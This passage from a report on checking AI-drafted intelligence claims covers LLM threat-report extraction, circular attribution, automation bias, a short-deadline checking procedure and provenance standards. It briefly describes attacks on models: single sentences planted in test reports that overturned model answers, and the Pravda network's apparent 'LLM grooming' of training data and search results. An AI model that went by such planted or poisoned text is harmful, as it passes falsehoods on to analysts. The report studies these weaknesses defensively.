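| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software flaws exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Way in | 53–68% | 74–83% |

About three in ten of the software flaws the models listed were wrong, and a security team that trusted the list might have patched the wrong software first. Mezzi and colleagues suggest that the models make these errors because a real report covers more than one attack, and may mention other groups that used the same method or older attacks by the same group. Further training on similar reports cut GPT-4o's precision on group names from 87% to 68%, but raised Gemini's precision on how attackers got in from 68% to 89%.

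The researchers also ran each test ten times on identical input. They call the models inconsistent, although the range for any extraction score was only about two percentage points wide. A small range doesn't rule out inconsistency, because the scores are averages over many reports and can hold steady while the answers about individual reports change.

#### Later results

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested newer models on the same collection of reports. On the reports set aside for testing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash found 81% to 98% of the right items, but only 6% to 34% of what they extracted matched the key. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol showed the same pattern. Qian counted every mention that a model extracted, while the key lists only the main items for each attack, so the two sets of figures can't be compared and don't show that models have become worse since 2025.

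In Qian's weighted sample of extracted items counted as wrong, 65.6% were background mentions, real names and flaws that the report contained but did not connect with the attack in question. Another 19.9% did belong to the attack but were missing from the answer key, and only 1.2% had no basis in the text. Other language models labelled the items, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution, but the difference between 65.6% and 1.2% is too large for labelling errors to matter much. An analyst who checks such a list by searching the report for each name will find nearly all of them, including those the report does not connect with the attack.

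Qian then planted single sentences in 45 test cases. A sentence that attributed something to the wrong party overturned confident answers in 96% to 100% of the cases. This mainly shows how much harm one wrong sentence in a source can do, since a model that follows the text it is given could hardly answer otherwise. In the other test, which is more worrying, the planted sentence mentioned an invented flaw and stated that it was unrelated to the attack, but models still linked the two in up to 27% of cases.

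Better methods can reduce such errors. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) has several specialised models propose what happened in an attack, then weigh the arguments for and against each proposal using evidence from the report. Adding conflicting statements, or text from other reports, reduced its precision about half as much as it reduced that of the leading models used for comparison.

Invention is a bigger problem with other kinds of material. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) describes a test of three models on 45 sandbox reports, which record what a malicious program did on an isolated computer. The models listed attack techniques that the reports gave no evidence for. They also found only 363 to 461 of the 1,472 labelled indicators, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attack. All three missed masquerading, in which malware is disguised as something harmless, although it was present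 in 21 of the reports.

#### Why attribution goes in circles

The attacker's name is the part of a threat report most exposed to circular reporting, because few people can check it. The company that investigated the break-in has the data from the victim's network but seldom publishes all of it, so everyone else works from the company's report.

Suppose one security company blames a group, X, for an attack on a port operator and lists a server that X is supposed to have used. A second company finds the same server in an attack on a shipyard and blames X because of it. A third summarises both reports and concludes that X specialises in shipping. Three companies now agree, but if the first was wrong about the server, they are all wrong. An analyst has to ask what each company observed and what it took from another's report to notice this.

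Companies often use different names for the same attackers, which makes their reports harder to compare. In *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) found 3,287 attacker names in 13,371 reports, under 17 naming systems from different companies. When a company repeats a rival's finding but uses its own name for the group, it can look like an independent source. Roa and colleagues doubt that the industry will adopt a common standard, because companies would have to share sensitive data that they keep private.

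AI agents may make errors in counting independent sources worse. *CTIFoundry* (2026) provides tools for agents that search threat reports, and its instructions for combining the tools include the rule that "a claim backed by multiple vendors is stronger than a single-source one". That is true only if the vendors investigated separately. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), human experts grade drafts for proper source attribution, among other qualities, but a draft can correctly credit all three companies in the shipping example and still present one guess as three independent ones.

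Disagreement between sources also causes trouble. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that conflicting reports caused problems in about 25% of cases for general-purpose models and 19% for specialised security agents. One agent linked the same incident to two groups, TA577 and TA551, because its sources were inconsistent. GPT-5 linked evidence to the right group 89% of the time but attributed whole campaigns correctly only 71% of the time. It scored 0.68 out of 1 at detecting false flags, meaning evidence that attackers plant to incriminate someone else.

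Models do worse without a report to read. When Mezzi and colleagues gave them only a group's name and a description, the best of the three models named the wrong country for 22% of groups. Even a correct answer means less in this test than in others, because the answer key presumably contains the attributions the industry has come to accept. A model that repeated a widely copied mistake would therefore be marked correct.

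### Copies made on purpose

Someone can make a false story look well supported by publishing copies of it. The best-known suspect is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Few people read it, and The Decoder, an AI news site, found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

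The American Sunlight Project, a research group, therefore suspected that the network was aimed at chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming": publishing so many copies of a story that it enters language models' training data or the results of their web searches. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested this in early 2025 by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022. About a third of the answers repeated the falsehood.

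Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to an article from UTS (2025), an Australian university. A separate test for that article used two of NewsGuard's prompts, and both ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the stories as false.

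The two audits' findings differ less than their figures do. NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network had spread, so its figure of one third is not the rate for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues used thirteen prompts, which are too few to establish that the rate is low, and they call their audit preliminary. A chatbot may also cite a page in order to reject its claims, so a citation alone doesn't show that the chatbot repeated those claims as true. Both tests used chatbots that are now well over a year old.

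Alyukov and colleagues think the sites turn up because of data voids, which are subjects with hardly any reliable pages. A chatbot that searches for such a subject can only find the pages that exist. Lawfare describes how the two explanations can combine, for example when a story spreads through fringe sites until it fills a gap that serious outlets have left. A visible citation to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page by searching, so it is weak evidence that the network's content is in the training data.

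For an intelligence analyst, the data void is the more troubling explanation, because many of her questions concern subjects that hardly anybody writes about, such as dredging at a minor port. An adversary would not need 3.6 million articles to mislead a model about such a subject. Ten websites carrying one invented story might supply most of the search results. As with any copied story, the signs are that the sites share wording, none names a reporter who was there, and all published after the same first appearance of the story.

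### When the source is too old

A source can be authentic, credible and correctly cited but no longer true. This may have happened in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports that US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the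 final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The role of AI is therefore unsettled. If the intelligence was out of date, a model might have failed to account for its age, or the operation might have moved too fast for people to ask about it. It is also possible that AI contributed nothing and a list drawn up by hand would have contained the same error.

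A database entry can carry a later date than the observation behind it. For example, an analyst might label a building as a barracks from a 2014 satellite picture, and a clerk might correct the spelling of the street in 2025. The database now dates the entry to 2025. If a model cites the entry for "the building is a barracks", the citation passes a support check, and a removal test would show that the entry influenced the answer. But the citation does not show that the building was last examined in 2014.

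The date in an ICD 206 endnote is the date of the document, which may be years later than the observation it contains. For anything that can move, close or change its use, the analyst needs both dates, because a wide gap between them is a sign that the observation may be out of date.

### Recalled reports and the summaries that survive them

An agency that finds an error in a report it has sent out can issue a corrected version or recall the report. In outline, it notifies every recipient, giving the report's number and the reason. Recipients replace or remove their copies, then have to find and correct any of their own products that relied on the report. The endnotes that ICD 206 requires make this feasible, because staff can search them for the report's number.

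The link from a claim to its source can break even when no AI is involved. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that one of its Iraqi sources was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Some months later analysts were using the report again. The presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence found in 2005 that the report had reached the October 2002 estimate on Iraq and then Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.

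An AI summary is harder to recall than a report because it often has no number or list of recipients. Suppose the harbour master corrects his log on 10 May, because dredging had stopped only for a day's repairs, and the agency recalls document A. A search for the log's number finds the port warning, which cites it in an endnote. The search misses a summary that a model wrote for a colleague on 5 May, because the text she saved in her notes doesn't include the number: "Dredging at the port has halted. Reopening unlikely before winter."

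The following week another analyst asks a model about the port. The retrieval software searches the shared files, no longer finds document A, and returns the saved summary as the best match for "dredging". The model writes a new sentence and cites the summary, which does support it. Deleting document A has made matters worse, because the analyst can't open it and discover the correction. She would be better off if the agency had left a marker in its place with the report number, the recall date and the reason.

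If somebody has trained a model on the agency's reports, deleting files won't remove the claim from its training memory either.

Agencies sometimes retract reports for reasons other than factual error. The CIA, for example, cited bias as its reason for retracting reports in early 2026. A sentence that a model took from one of those reports might still be true, so an analyst who finds it in an old summary needs to know why the agency retracted the report before deciding whether to delete the sentence or look for another source.

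## How can an analyst check AI-drafted claims when time is short?

An analyst with half an hour before a deadline can't check every claim in a draft. Her best plan is to find the few claims the judgment depends on and read the source passages cited for them. Experiments suggest that people check very little when left to themselves, and more when checking is easy.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

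Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is preferring one's own judgment to a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. In 1988, for example, the combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

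In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both faults. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. Over-reliance followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

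In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants from the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

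The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge they can't prove this. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Neither group consisted of working analysts, who read documents rather than recognise aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI merely agreed, leaving no answer to change. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 easy trials with AI advice that the cadets should have had.

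#### What a deadline does

Time pressure makes over-reliance on AI worse. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured how much 28 participants in a pathology experiment relied on an AI system's estimates when judging tissue images. The average reliance score rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, while participants' confidence in their own decisions hardly changed.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) compares time pressure with the threat of losing money. Time pressure lowered accuracy and made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The threat of losing money made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but had little effect on how well they used that advice. High stakes may encourage an analyst to think for longer, but a deadline can leave her too little time to do so.

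In *Judgment Under Tempo* (2026), Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is quick to produce and easy to read, which gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. These pressures rarely cause an immediate error. If that is right, an agency could go months without a visible mistake while its analysts lose the habit of checking. Edmondson recommends that analysts make their choice of posture explicit. One way to apply this would be to decide before drafting whether a product is a quick alert or a considered assessment, and set aside checking time accordingly.

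### Who opens the citation?

A citation can raise trust even if nobody reads it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted its answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Even that figure is generous, because hovering over a citation, which displayed its web address, counted as checking it.

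For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with links taken from other people's questions. These random citations earned less trust than real ones. But in a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that references raised trust in AI search results by the same amount whether they were valid or invalid, including broken and invented references. The results may differ because a link taken from somebody else's question often looks out of place. The citation to document D in the port warning would not, because D does discuss the operator's insurance.

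*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measures what people gain by opening sources. In its main experiment, 308 people answered hard yes-or-no questions with help from an AI system. They did not know that the system was wrong half the time, and 189 of them never clicked on a source.

| When sources were available | Did not click | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 49.2% | 60.1% |
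| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 24.2% | 37.0% |
| Average time per question | 1.08 minutes | 2.11 minutes |

People who clicked through to a source gave better answers and took about a minute longer. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the benefit may reflect the kind of person who clicks. When the AI was wrong, people who had clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time (middle row), so opening a source is not a complete check.

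All these participants were members of the public, with no professional duty to check claims. Evidence about working intelligence analysts is scarce. In *VisPile* (2025), six professional analysts from US agencies each spent an hour with a tool that uses a language model to search and summarise documents. They mainly tried the features that spared them reading. One said the tool had many "features for not reading documents, and I want to use those features". The sessions used a practice dataset and did not measure accuracy, so they don't show how many errors the analysts would have missed. They do suggest that a checking procedure has to be short, because analysts turn to these tools to read less.

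### When does an explanation help?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI system's explanation of its answer helps people only so far as it lets them verify that answer. They list 29 experimental tasks and compare how well a person working with an AI system did against either alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where the explanation made the answer easy to verify. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations made verification possible, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

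Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can check whether the route crosses a wall. For factual questions, the closest equivalent is a short quotation from a source she trusts. An account of which factors influenced the model doesn't let her check the answer this way, so Fok and Weld consider the account's faithfulness to the model's workings largely irrelevant to a decision.

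Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea in five maze-solving studies with 731 people. They treat over-reliance as a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against the likely gain. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where checking a route took much less effort than finding one. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more.

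More recent work on documents has found similar results. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three kinds of help for people verifying AI answers: the whole source document, the passages that best matched the answer, and an explanation written by a model. Passages and explanations both saved time, but the explanations led people to accept more answers, including wrong ones.

Showing people the evidence for a draft's claims does not always lead them to correct it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI answer into claims and sets each beside the evidence from scientific papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI's text less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited it about as much. They valued checking individual claims in principle, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated screen made this difficult. An analyst may likewise distrust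 a draft but send it out unchanged because she can't tell which sentence to fix first.

### A procedure for a short deadline

The six steps below are in order of priority, so an analyst can stop when time runs out. No experiment has tested them together on intelligence analysts, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

#### Mark the claims on which the judgment depends

Suppose a draft contains 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and there is time to check 10. If the analyst picks 10 at random, the first wrong claim has a 30 in 40 chance of escaping. If it does, the second has a 29 in 39 chance, and so on. The chance that all four escape is:

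> (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

She therefore has about a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong with a draft in which one claim in ten is false. On average she finds one of the four false claims, and she finds all four about once in 435 attempts. To bring the chance of missing all four below 5%, she would have to check 21 claims, more than half the draft.

She can do better by asking whether the judgment would change if each claim were false. Suppose the answer is yes for 8 of the 40. She checks those 8 and uses the other 2 checks on claims picked at random from the remaining 32. The table assumes that a check always finds an error if there is one.

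| | 10 checks at random | 8 key claims, then 2 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a given error among the key claims | 25% | 100% |
| Chance of catching a given error elsewhere | 25% | 6% |
| Errors caught on average, if errors are spread evenly | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of catching nothing, if all 4 errors are elsewhere | 30% | 76% |

Ranking claims by consequence finds the errors that could overturn the judgment, though it does not find more errors on average. Its main risk, shown in the last row, is that when all the errors are in background claims, the analyst will probably find none of them and may conclude that the whole draft is sound. Those errors can still do harm later. The invented West Ham match was a minor detail in a police report, but the force later had to defend it in public.

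The analyst can also rank the claims wrongly, because a model's draft may present a forecast as resting on two facts when it depends mostly on a third. She should therefore look for key claims in the whole draft, including those the forecast doesn't cite, before reading the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before forming their own view can become anchored to it.

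The two random checks guard against a bad ranking. Two checks are too few to estimate the error rate in one draft, but an analyst who records the results over 50 drafts will have 100, enough to roughly estimate the error rate among claims she would otherwise not check.

Which claims to check first depends on how likely each is to be wrong, as well as on the consequences of an error. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force on combining information from different kinds of collection, concludes that analysts can and should anticipate how an AI system will fail. An analyst who understands the limits of a model's training data can predict some of its errors. If two claims matter equally, she might first check the one about last week's events or about a company with a common name.

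#### Open the passage, not the summary

For each marked claim, the analyst should read the source's own words, because a model's explanation of why the source supports the claim is a poor substitute. The 2026 comparison of passages and explanations is the best evidence for this. An older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also supports it. When ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, people who used them to check facts did worse than people who saw retrieved passages, or even no evidence. Showing people both passages and explanations brought no further benefit.

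A short passage can also mislead if the next paragraph retracts what it reports. *To Believe or Not To Believe* suggests that people may be more accurate with the full document when the question is complex. A sensible rule is to read the surrounding paragraph to check an ordinary fact, and more of the document when the claim depends on a condition or on several parts of the text.

#### Compare names, dates, numbers and negations

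People often miss errors even when they open the source, so the analyst needs to know what to look for. She can underline every name, date, number, negation and qualifier (such as "may" or "reportedly") in the claim, then match each one to the passage. If something has no match, the passage may not support the claim. This takes seconds and catches small changes that reverse the meaning, such as a missing "not" or a "review" that has become a "loss".

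She should also compare the draft's figures with each other. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Dividing one by the other gives about half, so a reader could catch the contradiction without opening any source. When a wrong answer came with an explanation that contradicted itself like this, 30.3% of participants' answers were right, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions helped, but most people overlooked them.

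#### Look for a common origin

When two or more sources support a marked claim, the analyst should check whether one copied another by looking at which was published first, whether the later one names the earlier, and whether they share unusual wording. A copy doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. The case for this step rests more on probability than on experiments on checking. The analyst can skip it for claims with one source and for claims that don't affect the judgment.

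If an analyst can't establish where several reports came from, she should count them as one. This is safer when the risk is overconfidence, but it would understate a threat if the reports were independent.

#### Search once for contrary evidence

The first four steps check only what is in the draft, so they can't show what the model left out. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis*, from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, describes how analysts in the Curveball case discounted or ignored contrary evidence.

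With a few minutes left, the analyst can run one search for evidence against the judgment and look through the documents the model received but did not cite. She can also ask the model for the best case against its own conclusion. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, showing people an argument for each side reduced their reliance on wrong explanations, although it was not clearly better than showing them the passages. The model's counterargument is mainly useful for suggesting what to search for.

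A single search that finds no contrary report is only weak evidence that none exists.

#### Label what was not checked

If the analyst checked 10 claims out of 40, the reader should know which 10. ICD 206 allows the full sourcing for an urgent warning to follow within 30 days, but a commander who acts on the warning today can't wait for it.

Labelling each sentence "checked" or "not checked" might make readers suspicious of both. Li and Aral coloured parts of AI answers to show how confident the model was, which made people trust the answers less whether the confidence was high or low. However, that experiment tested labels for the model's confidence, not for what a person had checked. The West Point results are more encouraging, since cadets gave more weight to an adviser when they knew it had been extensively tested. Trained readers may use such labels well, but somebody should test this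 on people who read intelligence.

An analyst should label each claim with what they did to check it. "Compared with the harbour log" is more useful than "verified", which might mean that the analyst read the source or only that they saw the link worked.

### The port warning with three documents' worth of time

Suppose the analyst has time to open only three of the six documents behind the port warning. The warning says that dredging stopped [A], two survey ships left [B][C], the operator has lost its insurance [D], and the port will probably not reopen before winter [A][B].

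She starts with the forecast and asks which claims would change it if they were wrong. The insurance claim matters most, and the claim that dredging has stopped comes second. So she first opens document D, the source for the insurance claim, even though the forecast doesn't cite it. There she finds "under review", not the draft's "has lost". She then opens A, which confirms both the stoppage and its date.

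One document remains. She could open B, but a search for "dredg" in the two uncited documents takes a few seconds and finds the word in F. Suppose that F reports that the dredgers are due back in June. The forecast has now lost its strongest support and met evidence against it. She rewrites the warning:

> We have no grounds to forecast that the port will stay shut until winter. Dredging stopped on 3 May [A], but the dredgers are due back in June [F]. The operator's insurance is under review [D]. Two survey ships reportedly left within a week [B][C]. We have not opened reports B and C or checked whether they are independent.

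If she had opened three of the six documents at random, she would have had only a one-in-five chance of including both D and F. The drawback of her order is that she never learns that C copies B. The reader learns of that gap from the last sentence of the warning, and a colleague can close it later.

Her check was easy in this example because a single word search found the contrary report. If F had described "maintenance of the channel" without mentioning dredging, she would probably have missed it and kept a forecast that relied on document A.

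### Tools that check a draft

An automatic support checker can do some of the searching and matching by testing all 40 claims before the analyst checks any herself. At the success rates in Zyskind's experiment with altered questions, it would flag about six claims, of which three or four would be wrong. She could check all six and still have four checks left for the most important claims it passed.

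The danger is in the claims a checker doesn't flag. If an analyst stops reading those claims, every error the checker misses reaches the reader. These are errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues distinguish them from errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. Their experiment measured only errors of commission.

The way a tool displays evidence also matters. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged a tool that returns the parts of a document behind a model's answer. They found long extracts hard to interpret, even when nothing in them was unnecessary. One suggested highlighting sentences and showing which part of the answer each one supported. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) shows the evidence a little at a time,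 in ranked order, so that the reader can stop when she has seen enough. The design is promising but not yet proven, since only five people took part in the user study. It suits claims that one good sentence can settle. If a claim is disputed, an analyst who stops early could miss conflicting evidence.

Listing a draft's sources is an easier job for software. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied reports by working financial analysts and used a model to identify the distinct sources, topics and methods in 198 segments of text. When people checked the model's output, 2.8% of the sources were wrong or missing, compared with 10.8% of the topics. An intelligence analyst could use such a list to quickly see whether a forecast relies on a single document.

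#### REASON

Most of these tools compare a draft with sources it already cites, but IARPA's *REASON* (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) programme is developing software that points analysts to important evidence they have not considered. The software is also meant to help them work out which competing explanation has the strongest support. It is designed to do both while the analyst is still writing, either automatically or on request.

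That timing is good because an analyst who learns about document F while drafting can easily change the forecast, but after three managers have approved the text, the analyst has a reason to explain F away. In the port example, such software might suggest F as evidence on dredging and offer "short maintenance stoppage" as another explanation.

REASON's suggestions would carry the usual risks of machine advice. If the software suggests nothing, an analyst may take that as proof that she has considered everything. It would also need access to the right reports. IARPA uses Curveball to illustrate the problem, but the decisive facts in that case concerned his honesty, and evidence of his fabrications did not reach policymakers. Software could have shown an analyst those doubts only if somebody had recorded them where it could search.

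Warren and colleagues also warn about tool fatigue. They advise the Air Force to be selective and to prefer tools that fit the way analysts already work, which reduces the need for training. The researchers who tried *PaperTrail* would probably agree. Putting a button that opens the cited passage at the right line beside each sentence may help analysts more than a separate screen of scores.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

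A sceptical manager could object that an analyst who has to read the sources anyway might as well have written the draft. According to a contributor to The Cipher Brief, an analyst may already receive a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, validation of the sourcing, and approval.

Whether an analyst can check every claim and still save time depends on how long each check takes. Suppose an assessment with 40 claims takes four hours to write by hand, and a model with some prompting produces a draft in 20 minutes. The model has saved 220 minutes, or 5.5 minutes per claim. If a check takes 3 minutes, checking every claim takes two hours, and the analyst still finishes 100 minutes sooner than by hand. If a check takes 6 minutes, checking them all takes more time than the model saved. She can then check only the most important claims, or write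 the assessment herself.

This comparison is slightly biased against using the model, because drafts written by analysts also contain errors and need review. But it also leaves out an advantage of writing from the sources. An analyst who does so has read them, including the parts that did not fit, and can answer a commander's questions about them, while one who has checked ten passages knows only those passages.

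The objection is therefore stronger for judgments than for facts. Confirming that a cited log records a stoppage on 3 May is much quicker than finding the log. No passage can confirm a forecast about winter in the same way, and looking for contrary evidence takes about as long whether a person or a model wrote the draft. A model saves the most time on summaries of events with many citations, and the least on the judgments that matter most to the commander.

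Vasconcelos and colleagues' results suggest that analysts are more likely to skip the checks than to lose time on them. When checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, people tend to accept the machine's answer. An analyst under pressure will probably do the same, and her manager will see only that she finished early. An agency that wants the checks done has to count them as part of the job, for instance by setting deadlines that include them.

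Even an analyst who makes every check could lose skill over the years. Warren and colleagues warn that sense-making skills may atrophy as the Air Force adopts AI. They recommend a plan to prevent this, which could include datasets for training analysts to recognise useful information for themselves. The first step of the checking procedure depends on that skill, because an analyst who has never worked out for herself what closes a port may not see that the insurance matters.

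## What record should travel with each claim?

When an analyst opens document D and finds that the operator's insurance is only "under review", everyone who later handles the port warning needs to know. The endnote that ICD 206 requires has no place for this finding. It identifies the document, but not which passage she read, what she compared it with or when. Unless she records her check where it stays attached to the sentence, the next analyst has to repeat it or assume that somebody did it.

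A record of eight entries would be enough. Existing formats can hold most of them, and software can fill in about half. A person still has to fill in the entries on whether the source supports the claim and where the source got its information.

### Formats that already exist

Four formats cover parts of the job. They differ most in what they describe, which is often something larger than a claim.

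| Format | Describes | Can record about a claim | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRC.XML | Citations in US intelligence products | Which report it cites | Whether the report supports it |
| PROV | Anything, and the steps that produced it | Which documents, people and software were involved | Whether a document influenced it, unless somebody tests this |
| STIX | Cyber threats | Its author, references and confidence | Whether the author copied it |
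| C2PA | A file, such as a photograph or a report | Who signed the file and whether it has changed since | Whether it is true |

ODNI's *Source Citations* sets out SRC.XML, which turns the citations in an analytic product into tagged text that software can read. The tags would speed up the search for products that cite a recalled report. ODNI also wants collectors to see how often analysts use what they gather, so they can manage their resources better. A companion ODNI specification adds tags for the body of a publication, its classification markings and "knowledge assertions". The latest public release of SRC.XML is a 2015 version revised in May 2022, so it predates ODNI's rules on AI.

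PROV comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes history in terms of entities (such as documents), activities (which use and produce entities) and agents (which are responsible for them). Three lines in its notation could describe how the insurance sentence came about:

> used(drafting, document-D)
> wasGeneratedBy(sentence-3, drafting)
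> wasDerivedFrom(sentence-3, document-D)

Software can log the first two lines automatically, and they are roughly what ICD 505's traceability clause requires. The third line, a derivation, is a stronger statement because it means the document affected the sentence. It is false in the port example, where the sentence came from what the model learned in training. A program that logged a derivation for every citation would record this influence as fact when nobody had tested for it.

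PROV can also record who made a provenance record and how, using what W3C calls a bundle. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, describes PROV as intentionally not tied to any particular field. An agency would therefore have to add its own terms for classification and source credibility.

#### STIX and the meaning of 70

STIX is the standard way for security companies to exchange threat data, and it comes closest to describing single claims. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) represents the statement that a certain group ran a campaign as a separate object, which can have its own author, references and confidence value from 0 to 100. The author can permanently revoke the object, which would help with recalls.

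Most of this is optional. OASIS allows authors to stay anonymous. If the author's name is missing, the source of the information is undefined. A reference needs only a source's name and one further detail. One official example consists of a company's name and the words "Threat report".

The confidence value is hard to interpret because its meaning can change when it is converted to another scale. OASIS provides conversion tables, and software that presents the value on one of the scales they cover must use them. A value of 70 becomes "high" on a simple scale of confidence, "probably true" on the Admiralty scale and "likely" on the scale from ICD 203. The last conversion expresses confidence as likelihood, but under ICD 203, analysts are supposed to keep the two separate. On the Admiralty scale, any value from 80 to 100 becomes "confirmed by other sources", so a company that gave its own uncorroborated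 finding a 90 would appear to have confirmation.

STIX also gives only limited help with circular reporting. Two companies that report the same internet address should give it the same identifier, so an analyst can see that both reports involve one server. But their claims about who used the server normally get separate random identifiers, even if one company copied the other. Revoking the original claim would not revoke the copy.

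#### Signed files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. The history, called a Content Credential, contains statements about where the file came from, what tools changed it and whether AI was involved. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anybody changes the file, the code no longer matches it. When somebody combines several files into one, each becomes an "ingredient" and can keep its own history.

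A credential on the port warning would have revealed the editor's deletion of "reportedly", unless the editor's software signed a new version, but it would not have shown that the claim was false. C2PA says its credentials show whether a history is intact and who vouches for it, and leave readers to judge whether the content is true. For example, a genuine photograph of an empty dock, signed by the camera, doesn't show that the port has closed.

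Credentials can also be incomplete, and people can remove them. One of C2PA's methods for plain text hides the credential in invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium objects in *Embedded metadata in plain text* that this breaks the Unicode Standard's requirements for those characters. Credentials are therefore more useful for the photographs and documents an analyst receives than for the sentences she writes.

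### Quotations that software can verify

Other systems restrict a model's citations to exact passages, or pointers to them, and software can confirm that the passages exist. The blogger Simon Willison describes an early version by Matt Yeung, called deterministic quoting, which copies quotations directly from the source document so that the model can't reword them.

Anthropic guarantees that the citations from its own feature point to real places in the supplied documents, but not that a response will include any. It advises developers who are extracting data to check that each item has a value and at least one citation, and warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a common data format, may produce few citations or none. The feature can't cite a scanned PDF without extractable text, which would matter to an agency with old paper files. According to Anthropic, the model also can't cite a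 document's title or the background notes a developer supplies with it. If a source's date or reliability appears only in those notes, no citation will show it.

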